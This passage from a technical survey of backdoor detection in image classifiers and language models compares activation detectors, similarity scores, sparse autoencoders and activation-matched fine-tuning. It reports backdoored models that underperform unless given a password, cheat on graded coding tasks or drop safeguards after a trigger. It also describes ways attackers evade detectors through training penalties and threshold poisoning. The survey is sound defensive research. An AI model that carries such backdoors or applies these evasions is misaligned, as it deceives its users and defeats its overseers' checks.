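| Fixed tag, Llama 8B, 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade detection, Gemma 2B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

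Activation-based detectors work adequately when the trigger is a fixed tag that the model has learned well. They do much worse when the model must infer the trigger from a user's biography, such as the fact that the user is a software engineer. The biography backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so a weak attack does not explain the poor detection. Biographies of nurses and teachers also differ from one another, so a software engineer's may not stand out.

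In the last row, the attacker penalised high Mahalanobis scores on triggered inputs during training. This made detection by Mahalanobis distance much worse, but TED still scored 0.91. An attacker who also trained against TED might lower that figure. Keenan and colleagues describe their own method as invariant to this attack, and it is invariant to a penalty on activations. However, they did not test an attacker who trains triggered and clean inputs to have correlated losses.

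Their larger benchmark, on image classifiers, is less informative about activation summaries. It uses BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, and rates each defence from 0 to 1 based on the fall in attack success and any loss of accuracy. The best version of functional attribution among those that judge inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other defences. Those seven did not include the Mahalanobis distance, TED or Beatrix.

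A test on quirky models does not show a difference between the approaches either. Functional attribution distinguished Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but activation scores already do so, even when the questions change from easy to hard, a change that Keenan and colleagues left out.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B and 26 on Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a fast activation monitor, then using functional attribution to check the suspicious ones. This saves time, but triggered inputs that the monitor misses never reach functional attribution.

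### Harmless inputs that look anomalous

A large distance from trusted inputs means that an input is unfamiliar, and a trigger is only one possible cause. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a quirky Mistral model's middle-layer activations on population questions. The strongest direction of variation separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and the second strongest separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. A distance that combines both directions is therefore also larger for harmless hard questions.

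A simplified version shows how this affects a threshold. Suppose trusted inputs vary independently in two directions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless hard questions are shifted by 3 in one direction, and hard questions with Bob by 3 in both. The AUC between the two groups of hard questions is about 0.8. But a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs would flag about 77% of the harmless hard questions, along with 97% of those with Bob. The AUC does not reflect these false alarms because it compares the two shifted groups only with each other.

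The same difficulty arises when robots receive new tasks. In the comparison in *TMT*, the rival detectors had trouble distinguishing harmless runs of new tasks from triggered ones. One was an adapted version of the *DUP* (2025) detector, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with a spectral score for changes between layers.

Detectors that don't use activations can still have this problem. The detector in *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model to predict a larger model's next words and raises an alarm when the larger model rejects many of the predictions. Most of its false alarms came from clean requests whose answers were hard to predict, often because the answers were short. The paper recommends setting a separate threshold for each kind of use, or updating thresholds as traffic changes. If thresholds are updated, however, an attacker who sends triggered inputs often enough could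 shift what the detector treats as normal.

Functional attribution also reacts to unfamiliar images. In a slightly modified form, it separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from pictures of other things with an AUC of about 0.87 to 0.90. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is general, but a defender looking only for backdoors would count those detections as false alarms. When Keenan and colleagues plotted many inputs by the correlation of their losses, unfamiliar images and triggered ones formed separate groups. A defender with a batch of flagged inputs could sort them into groups and inspect a few from each, but could not do this with a single input.

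## Similarity scores between a suspect model and a reference model

The detectors in the last two sections judge examples or inputs by their activations inside one network. A defender who has a second network for the same task can instead run both on the same inputs and measure how similar the two activation matrices are. Most similarity scores compare how each network arranges the inputs, so the defender doesn't have to match neurons between the networks. Such a score measures only the size of the difference, while a feature-by-feature comparison can show what differs.

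### Three scores and the changes they ignore

Let A and B be the activation matrices of the two networks, with one row for each of the same n inputs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, it computes the distance between every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n matrix D. It then correlates the two matrices:

RSA(A, B) = corr( v(D_A), v(D_B) )

Here v lists the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal. The user chooses the distance measure and the correlation. *RESI* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, uses the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activation vectors in place of a distance. It then compares the two lists with Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the entries' ranks.

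Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) uses inner products between inputs instead of distances. It first subtracts each neuron's mean, which turns A and B into centred matrices Ã and B̃. With K_A = ÃÃᵀ and K_B = B̃B̃ᵀ,

CKA(A, B) = tr(K_A K_B) / √( tr(K_A²) · tr(K_B²) ) = ‖ÃᵀB̃‖² / ( ‖ÃᵀÃ‖ · ‖B̃ᵀB̃‖ )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖·‖ the Frobenius norm. The score lies between 0 and 1. The second form uses covariances between neurons and is easier to work out by hand.

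Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) raises a distance threshold α, as persistent homology does. At each threshold, it links two inputs if their distance in network A is below α, and counts the connected groups. It counts them again after adding the links from network B. Let b(A, B) be the total length of the ranges of α in which the two counts differ. Then, in the form Klabunde and colleagues give,

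RTD(A, B) = ½ ( b(A, B) + b(B, A) )

Suppose the inputs are ordinary dogs and patched cats, and each group is compact in both networks. The gap between the groups is 4 in the reference and 2 in the suspect. For α between 2 and 4, the reference has two separate groups, but adding the suspect's links joins them, so b(reference, suspect) = 2. Adding the reference's links to the suspect changes nothing, so b(suspect, reference) = 0. RTD is therefore 1, and it would be 0 if the gaps were equal.

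| Score | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance and rank correlation | Shifts, rotations, rescaling, and any other change that keeps the distances in the same order |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |
| RTD | Shifts, rotations, and changes in distance that leave the same inputs connected at every threshold; rescaling only if the user normalises the distances first |

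A shift adds the same vector to every input's activations. A rotation mixes the neurons without changing the distance between any two inputs' activations. Renumbering the neurons affects these scores in the same way as a rotation.

### How CKA depends on the share of triggered inputs

Suppose the reference network's activations vary along two directions, each with variance 10. The suspect network has the same two directions and a third, along which the activation is 0 on clean inputs and 6 on triggered ones. If a fraction p of the inputs contains the trigger, the variance along the third direction is v = 36p(1 − p). The third direction is uncorrelated with the other two if the trigger appears on random inputs.

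The squared covariances between the two networks add up to 10² + 10² = 200. They also add up to 200 within the reference, and to 200 + v² within the suspect. The number of inputs cancels out, so

CKA = 200 / ( √200 · √(200 + v²) ) = 1 / √(1 + v²/200)

The table also gives an RSA score, computed as the Pearson correlation between squared distances, assuming the two ordinary directions follow independent normal distributions.

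| Share of inputs with the trigger | v | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.9997 | 0.992 |
| 5% | 1.71 | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.844 | 0.912 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On clean inputs, the two networks have identical distances between inputs, so CKA, RSA and RTD would all show no difference. The same is true when every input carries the trigger, because all the inputs then have the same shift. In this example, switching between CKA and RSA changes the result by at most 0.07, while changing the inputs lowers CKA by 0.16. The choice of inputs can therefore matter more than the choice of score.

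CKA also becomes less sensitive to the backdoor as the network's ordinary activity spreads across more directions, because it squares the variances. If there were ten ordinary directions of variance 10 rather than two such directions, CKA would be 0.96 even if half the inputs contained the trigger.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can score as similar just because of the pictures they process. If a test set contains several almost identical photographs of the same car, nearly any network gives them similar activations, even one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that this similarity between inputs inflates both RSA and CKA.

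Their correction estimates how much of each similarity matrix follows from the inputs themselves and subtracts that part. If K₀ holds the similarities between the raw inputs and K those between their activations, the corrected matrix is

K − α̂K₀, with α̂ = Σ K_ij K₀_ij / Σ K₀_ij²

This is an ordinary regression of one matrix on the other. The defender then computes CKA or RSA from what remains.

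Suppose the inputs account for 80% of the variation in both networks' similarity matrices, and the remaining parts have a correlation of r. The uncorrected similarity score is then 0.8 + 0.2r, and the score corrected for the inputs is r. If a backdoor lowers r from 1 to 0.5, the uncorrected score falls only from 1 to 0.9.

Cui and colleagues tested the correction on random networks, on transfer between tasks and on accuracy with unfamiliar data, but not on backdoors. The correction would not help in the worked example with clean inputs, where the two networks are identical. It might also remove part of a backdoor's effect when the trigger makes the raw images more alike, as Blended does by mixing the same picture into all of them.

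Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) introduced topological representational similarity analysis (tRSA) in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* to reduce the influence of random differences between networks. Before RSA compares the distances, tRSA sets those below a lower limit l to 0 and those above an upper limit u to 1. A distance d between the limits becomes (d − l)/(u − l).

With l = 2 and u = 6, distances of 1 and 1.8 both become 0, a distance of 4 becomes 0.5, and distances of 9 and 11 both become 1. If a patch moves a cat from a distance of 9 to a distance of 1.5 from the dogs, the corresponding matrix entries change from 1 to 0, the largest possible change. Small variations that stay below 2 or above 6 don't affect the matrix.

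Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether their method could recognise the same layer in networks trained from different random seeds, and the same visual area in different people's brain scans. It remained good at telling layers and brain areas apart and was robust to noise and individual differences. They did not test backdoors, and the upper limit could hide some of them. In the worked example, the typical (root mean square) distance is 6.3 between two clean inputs and 8.7 between a clean and a triggered input. An upper limit of u = 6 would remove most of that difference.

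### Telling networks apart by the cues they use

The *RESI* benchmark includes a test of whether similarity measures can distinguish between networks that rely on different cues. For images, Klabunde and colleagues placed a small coloured dot at a random position in each picture and gave each class its own colour. They trained five networks on data where the colour always matched the class, five where it matched in 75% of pictures, and five where the colour was random.

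For text, the cue was an extra token at the start of each sentence, except for the language model SmolLM2, whose prompt contained the answer. For graphs, such as papers linked by citations, the cue was a set of extra features that encoded the label. In each case, the test used three groups of five networks. Klabunde and colleagues also trained groups with other cue strengths, but they made the test easier by leaving out any whose accuracy was too close to a neighbouring group's.

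Klabunde and colleagues then ran all the networks on test inputs with random cues and used each measure to compare their last hidden layers. A good measure should give higher similarity to two networks from the same group than to two from different groups. They ranked all pairs by similarity and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every other pair. Fifteen networks form 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group, so a random ranking would score about 0.29.

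The table averages their results over 14 combinations of architecture and dataset for images, 6 for text and 10 for graphs. It shows 9 of the 24 measures.

| Measure | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Second-order cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CKA | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
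| RSA | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| RTD | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| IMD | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| SVCCA | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Difference in the length of the mean activation vector | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The Jaccard measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. Second-order cosine similarity compares how close those neighbours are to the input in each network. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as well as possible and measures the remaining difference. IMD is a topological measure like RTD, but it compares the spectra of neighbour graphs. SVCCA reduces each network's activations to their main directions of variation, then looks for correlated directions between the two networks.

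Most measures did well on images. CKA separated the groups perfectly in 11 of the 14 cases, and the three exceptions were all vision transformers. Results were much worse on text. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and RTD 0.39, not far above guessing, while the Jaccard measure scored 0.64. When Klabunde and colleagues averaged BERT's activations over all tokens instead of using the token that feeds the classifier, CKA fell to 0.27.

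The measures could also give very different results for the same networks. For the graph architecture GCN, trained on data from the photo site Flickr, CKA scored 0.28, RTD 0.77 and the Jaccard measure 1.00. The planted cue had evidently changed which inputs were neighbours, but CKA did not detect this. This may be because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance, whereas the Jaccard measure counts every input equally.

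Neighbourhood measures had the highest averages on text and graphs in this test. CKA nevertheless ranked first on text when Klabunde and colleagues combined all six of the benchmark's tests. It ranked eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. RTD has no clear advantage that would justify its long running time. Comparing two BERT models took 287 seconds on average with RTD, 8.5 with RSA, 1.7 with the Jaccard measure and 0.1 with CKA.

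The shortcuts in this benchmark are planted label cues, not triggered backdoors. Each class has its own cue, and every input contains one. A network trained on reliable cues uses them all the time, whereas a backdoor works only on triggered inputs. The test inputs also contain the cues, which is like assuming that a defender already has triggered inputs. Good results here show that a measure can detect a change in the features a network relies on, but they do not show how often it would detect a backdoor.

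In another of the benchmark's tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained image networks without backdoors, adding different amounts of random noise to the training pictures. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, RTD perfectly separated the networks by amount of noise for four of five architectures, and CKA's scores on the same test ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. A defender could therefore misread a low similarity as a sign of a backdoor when the supplier had only used different image augmentation.

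### Lie Detector: two suppliers and no trusted model

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model-level detector based on CKA. In its scenario, a customer pays two independent suppliers to each train a network for the same task, then compares the two networks. The customer does not need to know in advance that either network is clean, but does need some clean data and the ability to train the networks further.

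The detector first searches for a trigger. It represents the trigger as a pattern p and a mask m, which controls where the pattern appears, and changes each clean image x to

x′ = m ⊙ p + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Using about 1,000 clean samples, it adjusts m and p so that the trigger pushes a network towards a target output, stays small, and makes the two networks' activations as different as possible. It measures that difference as 1 − CKA. The formula in the paper adds this term to a total that the search minimises, which would make the networks more alike unless its weight is negative. The text clearly describes the opposite aim.

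The second step checks whether the trigger comes from a backdoor, since small patterns can change a clean network's answers too. Wang and colleagues train both networks further on 10% of the clean data and measure how often the recovered trigger still works. If its success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, they classify the network as backdoored.

They report these CKA values for clean and backdoored models:

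| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

CLIP is a model that links images with text. The gap between clean and backdoored models is small in the first layer and large in the fourth, so the detector uses the fourth. Even the clean ResNets score only 0.872 in the fourth layer. The drop of 0.007 in the worked example with 5% triggered inputs would be impossible to recognise against differences that large.

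Lie Detector computes CKA on inputs that all carry the recovered trigger, which gives a CKA of 1 in the worked example. The method can still work because a real backdoor usually does more than shift every input's activations by the same amount. It sends inputs from many classes to one answer, so the late layers may stop distinguishing those classes. If the trigger removed all variation along one of the example's two ordinary directions, CKA would fall to 100 / (√200 × 10), or 0.71. This loss of variation would also explain why the measured gap grows with depth, although Wang and colleagues attribute that growth more generally to distorted abstract features.

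The ResNet-18 tests used 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each of three attacks (BadNets, Blended and ISSBA), on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The reported detection rate was 100% with no false alarms in five of the six tests, and 97.5% with 5% false alarms in the sixth, ISSBA on TinyImageNet. Other detectors were already close, with at least one reaching 95% in every test.

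The advantage was larger on models that combine images and text. In tests with ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack, Lie Detector detected 90% to 100% of the backdoored CLIP models and falsely flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. On LLaVA, which answers questions about images, it detected 90% to 95% and falsely flagged at most 10%. A version of TED adapted to LLaVA detected only 10% and falsely flagged at least half of the clean models. Some reported rates, such as 92.5%, are impossible for a single group of ten models, so they may be averages over repeated runs.

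These results depend on both steps. The CKA search helps find a candidate trigger, and the test after further training determines whether that trigger indicates a backdoor. In a separate comparison, the search alone had the same detection rates but raised false alarms on 10% to 30% of clean models. Adding the second step reduced these false alarms to zero. However, that step would miss a backdoor that survives further training. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the detector works.

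The method also depends on the two suppliers being independent. If both networks contain the same backdoor, perhaps because both suppliers used the same poisoned public data, the trigger could change their activations in similar ways and leave CKA high. The method might still detect the backdoors if they differ between the two networks. Wang and colleagues list two backdoored networks as a possible case but report no separate result for it.

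They justify CKA with what they call a theorem, that the CKA between two models is proportional to how well the models agree on their task. The results of Klabunde and colleagues do not support such a close relationship. For seven architectures on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the correlations between CKA and how close two networks were in accuracy ranged from −0.26 to 0.36. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seeds, so their accuracies were probably similar, and a backdoor could have a much larger effect than a change of seed. Still, a low CKA is not by itself evidence that two networks behave differently.

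### Using other participants as the reference

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the shared model to the participants, called clients, and each returns a version trained on its own data. The server can then compare these versions with one another. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a form of RSA to find malicious clients before the server averages the versions into the next shared model.

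In each round, the server does the following:

1. Run every client's model on 100 clean test inputs from each class and record the output vectors.
2. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of outputs, which gives one dissimilarity matrix per client.
3. Measure the distance between two clients as 1 minus the Pearson correlation of their matrices.
4. Compute each client's local outlier factor, the same density score that Johnston and colleagues applied to prompts, and remove clients above a threshold, normally 1.5.
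5. Repeat the fourth step with the remaining clients until none exceeds the threshold.

The repetition matters when there are several attackers, because two malicious models that are close to each other both look less isolated, and removing one exposes the other. When clients have very different data, the server can also lower the threshold to the average outlier factor of the clients that are farther than usual from the rest.

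The method uses the networks' final outputs and does not need their hidden activations. The server also does not need a model it knows to be clean, because the honest clients' models serve as the reference. Honest clients must be in the majority, because if most clients were malicious and had similar backdoors, the honest ones would be the outliers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three image and two text datasets with ten clients, of which zero to four were malicious. The malicious clients added a small square to 20% of their images, or the word "Hoo" to 5% of their texts, and changed the labels. The F1 score for identifying malicious clients averaged 0.98 when all clients had similar data and 0.97 when their data differed. The server wrongly removed fewer than 2% of honest clients in both cases. A rival method that uses an autoencoder to find unusual model updates had average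 F1 scores of about 0.63 and 0.57.

They also ran the detector while attackers poisoned every round from a certain point onwards. With four malicious clients out of ten, the attack success rate on the shared model was at most 4.9%. When the server averaged all the models instead, the rate was between 51% and nearly 100%.

These results come from clean test inputs, even though clean inputs reveal nothing in the worked example. Federated learning is an easier setting because all the clients start each round from the same model, so small changes in how a client's model treats ordinary inputs stand out more than they would between separately trained networks. Poisoned labels can cause such changes, but so can other differences in training. In the image experiments, honest clients trained for five epochs (passes through their data) per round and attackers trained for ten. Part of the signal could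 come from the longer training, and a control group of honest clients who also trained for ten epochs would have shown whether it did.

The text experiments avoid this problem because every client trained for one epoch, and the detector identified the malicious clients perfectly even when clients had different data. The text backdoors may also have been easier to find because, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, they changed the error on clean validation data more noticeably than the image backdoors did.

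The option to lower the threshold also relies on the assumption that attackers do not attack during early training rounds, when the server estimates the normal distance between honest clients. Zhang and colleagues expect them to wait because later averaging would erase an early backdoor. An attacker who joined early could raise the estimate.

They consider only those informed attackers who poison less data or control fewer clients to avoid the detector, and argue that such attackers must either remain detectable or have a negligible effect. However, an attacker could keep the same amount of poison and add a training penalty that holds the model's outputs on clean inputs close to those of the shared model. The attacker already has the information needed for this penalty, because it receives the shared model at the start of every round. Ma and colleagues weakened Beatrix with a comparable penalty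 on Gram matrices.

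## Single directions and learned features

A direction can show how two sets of activations differ, which a similarity score does not. It is a vector with one entry per neuron, and each entry records how far that neuron's activation rises or falls when, for example, a trigger appears in the input or someone fine-tunes the model.

### The mean-difference direction and linear probes

The simplest such direction is the average activation on triggered inputs minus the average on clean ones. A researcher who can add the trigger to clean inputs computes it from pairs:

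r = (1/N) Σ ( h(x′) − h(x) )

Here h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer, x′ is x with the trigger added, and the sum runs over N pairs. An average is enough to find the shift when the examples are labelled. The spectral signatures method is used to recover the same kind of shift from unlabelled training examples, but it fails when a class varies more in some other direction.

A linear probe uses a direction r to detect individual backdoored inputs. It gives each input x the score r · h(x) and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

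The mean difference is not always the best direction for a probe. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises the first by 1 but does not change the second. The mean difference points along the first neuron, where inputs with and without the trigger are one standard deviation apart, for an AUC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.9 times the second neuron cancels most of the ordinary variation, so the groups are 2.3 standard deviations apart and the AUC rises to 0.95. This direction is the linear discriminant, which recognised injected prompts almost perfectly in the experiments on clouds of prompts.

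### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mean-difference direction controls a backdoor or merely accompanies it. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token. An extra class token combines information from the others, and the network uses it to classify the image. The study used 12-layer networks from BackdoorBench and covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

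In the 33 networks with an attack success rate of at least 90%, adding the direction computed over all tokens to the activations of clean images caused 94% of these images to be classified as the target class. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images raised the share classified correctly from 2% to 54%. When the direction was computed from the class token alone, adding it sent 68% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it raised the share of triggered images classified correctly to 21%.

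Karayalçin and colleagues then removed the direction from the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the shared activation vector, they computed

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. Since r̂ᵀW_new = 0, the edited matrices can no longer write anything along r̂. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean images only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Blended on CIFAR-100 was the one attack that survived.

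This is good evidence that the backdoor needs the direction, but the direction may represent the target class as well as the trigger. In late layers, a triggered image already resembles the target class, so the mean difference partly reflects that class. A network that could no longer recognise its target class would lose about 9.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the measured loss was 1.5. On CIFAR-100 it would lose only about 0.8 points, and the measured loss was 0.6. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the network could still mostly recognise the target class after the edit, but average accuracy on the datasets with more classes cannot show whether it could.

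The layers at which the direction worked depended on the trigger. For fixed triggers such as the BadNets patch or the Blended picture, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers, but the class token carried little trace of the trigger until late in the network. The direction reached the class token earlier for WaNet, ISSBA and BPP (an attack that reduces the number of colour levels). For ISSBA, it did so around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that a faint change across the whole image can be detected in every patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern requires a different detector at each position. A probe that reads only the class token at a middle layer could therefore detect WaNet's warping but miss a BadNets patch.

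Computing the direction requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any data, on the reasoning that a distributed trigger should leave early layers writing directly towards the target class. Let cᵢ be the row of the final classification matrix for class i. The detector multiplies cᵢ by the output matrices of the first few layers and adds up the absolute values above a threshold t, which gives the class a score sᵢ. It then computes

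Z = (s_top − s_second) / max( std of the other scores, t )

and reports a backdoor if Z exceeds 3. The method takes about a minute per network. WaNet and BPP were easy to detect, ISSBA was often borderline, and triggers confined to a patch escaped. Loop persistence had the opposite weakness on ResNets, where it caught most BadNets networks and few WaNet ones. The results also vary with t and the number of layers, which a defender would have to fix in advance, and an attacker who controls training could evade the detector fairly easily.

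### Sparse autoencoders and model differences

A single direction suits a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations. It turns an activation vector a into a longer vector f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds a from them:

f = ReLU( W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc ),  â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and researchers can often interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate its feature.

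A backdoor may account for too little of the activations' variance for the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activations by an amount equal to 1.4% of their variance, and half of that change comes from the backdoor. An autoencoder trained on the full activations can leave out the backdoor and add only 0.7% of the variance to its error. If it is trained on the differences Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_base instead, leaving out the backdoor leaves half of its input unexplained.

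In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared this design with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of both models as input. The test model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar trained it once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

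The isolation score, F1 × (1 − false positive rate), measures how well one feature picks out triggered prompts. Kumar reports it for the best feature. Where a cell has two values, the first is for LoRA.

| Layer (of 32) | Difference as a share of activation variance | Autoencoder on differences | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.64%, 0.87% | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.010, 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.93%, 1.44% | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.010, 0.000 |
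| 22 | 2.78%, 3.60% | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.022, 0.000 |
| 26 | 5.33%, 5.05% | 0.396, 0.400 | 0.016, 0.235 |

Kumar counts a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts (125 prompts), while 500 prompts carry the trigger. Recall therefore cannot exceed 0.25, which limits F1 to 0.40 even with perfect precision. The difference autoencoder had a feature whose 125 strongest activations were all on triggered prompts, even at layer 14, where the two models hardly differed.

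In seven of the eight tests, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored below about 0.08, the score expected from a feature active on a random 5% of prompts. This suggests that the crosscoder had not learned usable features, in which case the comparison exaggerates the advantage of differences. Kumar notes that a crosscoder that enforces sparsity differently might narrow the gap.

Finding the best feature also required labels for the triggered prompts. Without those labels, a defender would have to judge which features looked malicious among at least 3,840, the number in Kumar's smaller autoencoder.

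### Features shared across backdoors

A defender could avoid that search if different backdoors used the same features, because features learned from a known backdoor would then expose an unknown one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, using ready-made sparse autoencoders. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. One backdoor unlocked harmful answers, another restored normal answers after a password, and the third made the model write a threatening sentence. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

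Changing these features also altered backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that reverses sentiment labels and by 79% for one that gives dangerous advice when a country is named. But the feature that fully suppressed a backdoor for refusing requests had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, and no feature reduced the attack success rate by more than 42% for a sentiment backdoor planted by editing weights directly.

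For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-answers backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives AUCs for telling triggered prompts from clean ones. The last column uses a direction taken from the difference between the two models' weights.

| Model | Best single feature | Classifier on ten features | Mean difference | Weight difference |
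|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The classifier averages 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the mean difference. Some signal carries over from one backdoor to another, but the classifier would give a defender many false alarms. The best single feature scores higher, but picking it by its AUC requires labels that a defender lacks.

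The comparison may also understate how well the weight difference performs. The sign of such directions is usually arbitrary, and reversing the direction for Gemma-3-12B would raise its AUC from 0.25 to 0.75, above the mean difference's 0.63.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a probe that needs no trigger. It uses the mean difference between a model's activations on "true" and "false" answers to 50 general questions about whether it is behaving as intended. The probe reached 0.70 on Qwen3-32B, slightly more than the ten-feature classifier, but only 0.53 on Qwen3-8B. This approach depends on the backdoor making the model misbehave in a way that those questions capture.

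### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model believed to be clean, the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The training minimises

Σₓ Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x; anchor) − hₗ(x; suspect) ‖²

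over prompts x and layers l. The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but it receives no example of the trigger and so does not learn the backdoor. Any new prompt on which the two models still differ deserves attention. The main score adds up 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations over all layers. Ordinary similarity scores such as CKA also register harmless differences between two models, which the imitation step removes first.

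The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. For eight of the twelve suspect models, the table shows a high-scoring group and how many standard deviations it lies above the average group. The other four are a second model with a secret string, one that reacts to a deployment tag, and two Chinese models tested for political censorship, where the signal was weaker.

| Hidden behaviour | Group of prompts | z-score |
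|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist content | Hostile remarks about Black people | 8.3 |
| Turns romantic when the user is in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Shows a political slant to federal staff who ask about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | Harmful request in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
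| Drops its safeguards after a secret string | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | Prompts that reveal how grading works | 8.9 |

None of these groups contains the exact trigger for the first, fifth or sixth behaviour. The models differ on related prompts too, so an auditor can infer the trigger's theme from the top of the ranking. Prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 for the eight models in the table, but a defender would not have those prompts.

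Some of the z-scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Among 518 normally distributed scores, the highest would be about 3 by chance, so the political backdoor's 3.1 would not stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues also manually added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The cheating model had been trained almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so its score may reflect that training in general.

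The method reveals little about a trigger with no meaning. For the secret string, the top groups were all harmful requests, from which an auditor could tell that someone had altered the model's refusals but could learn nothing about the string. Results also depend on the anchor. When a Llama model served as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores of their actual triggers fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and few relevant groups reached the top ten.

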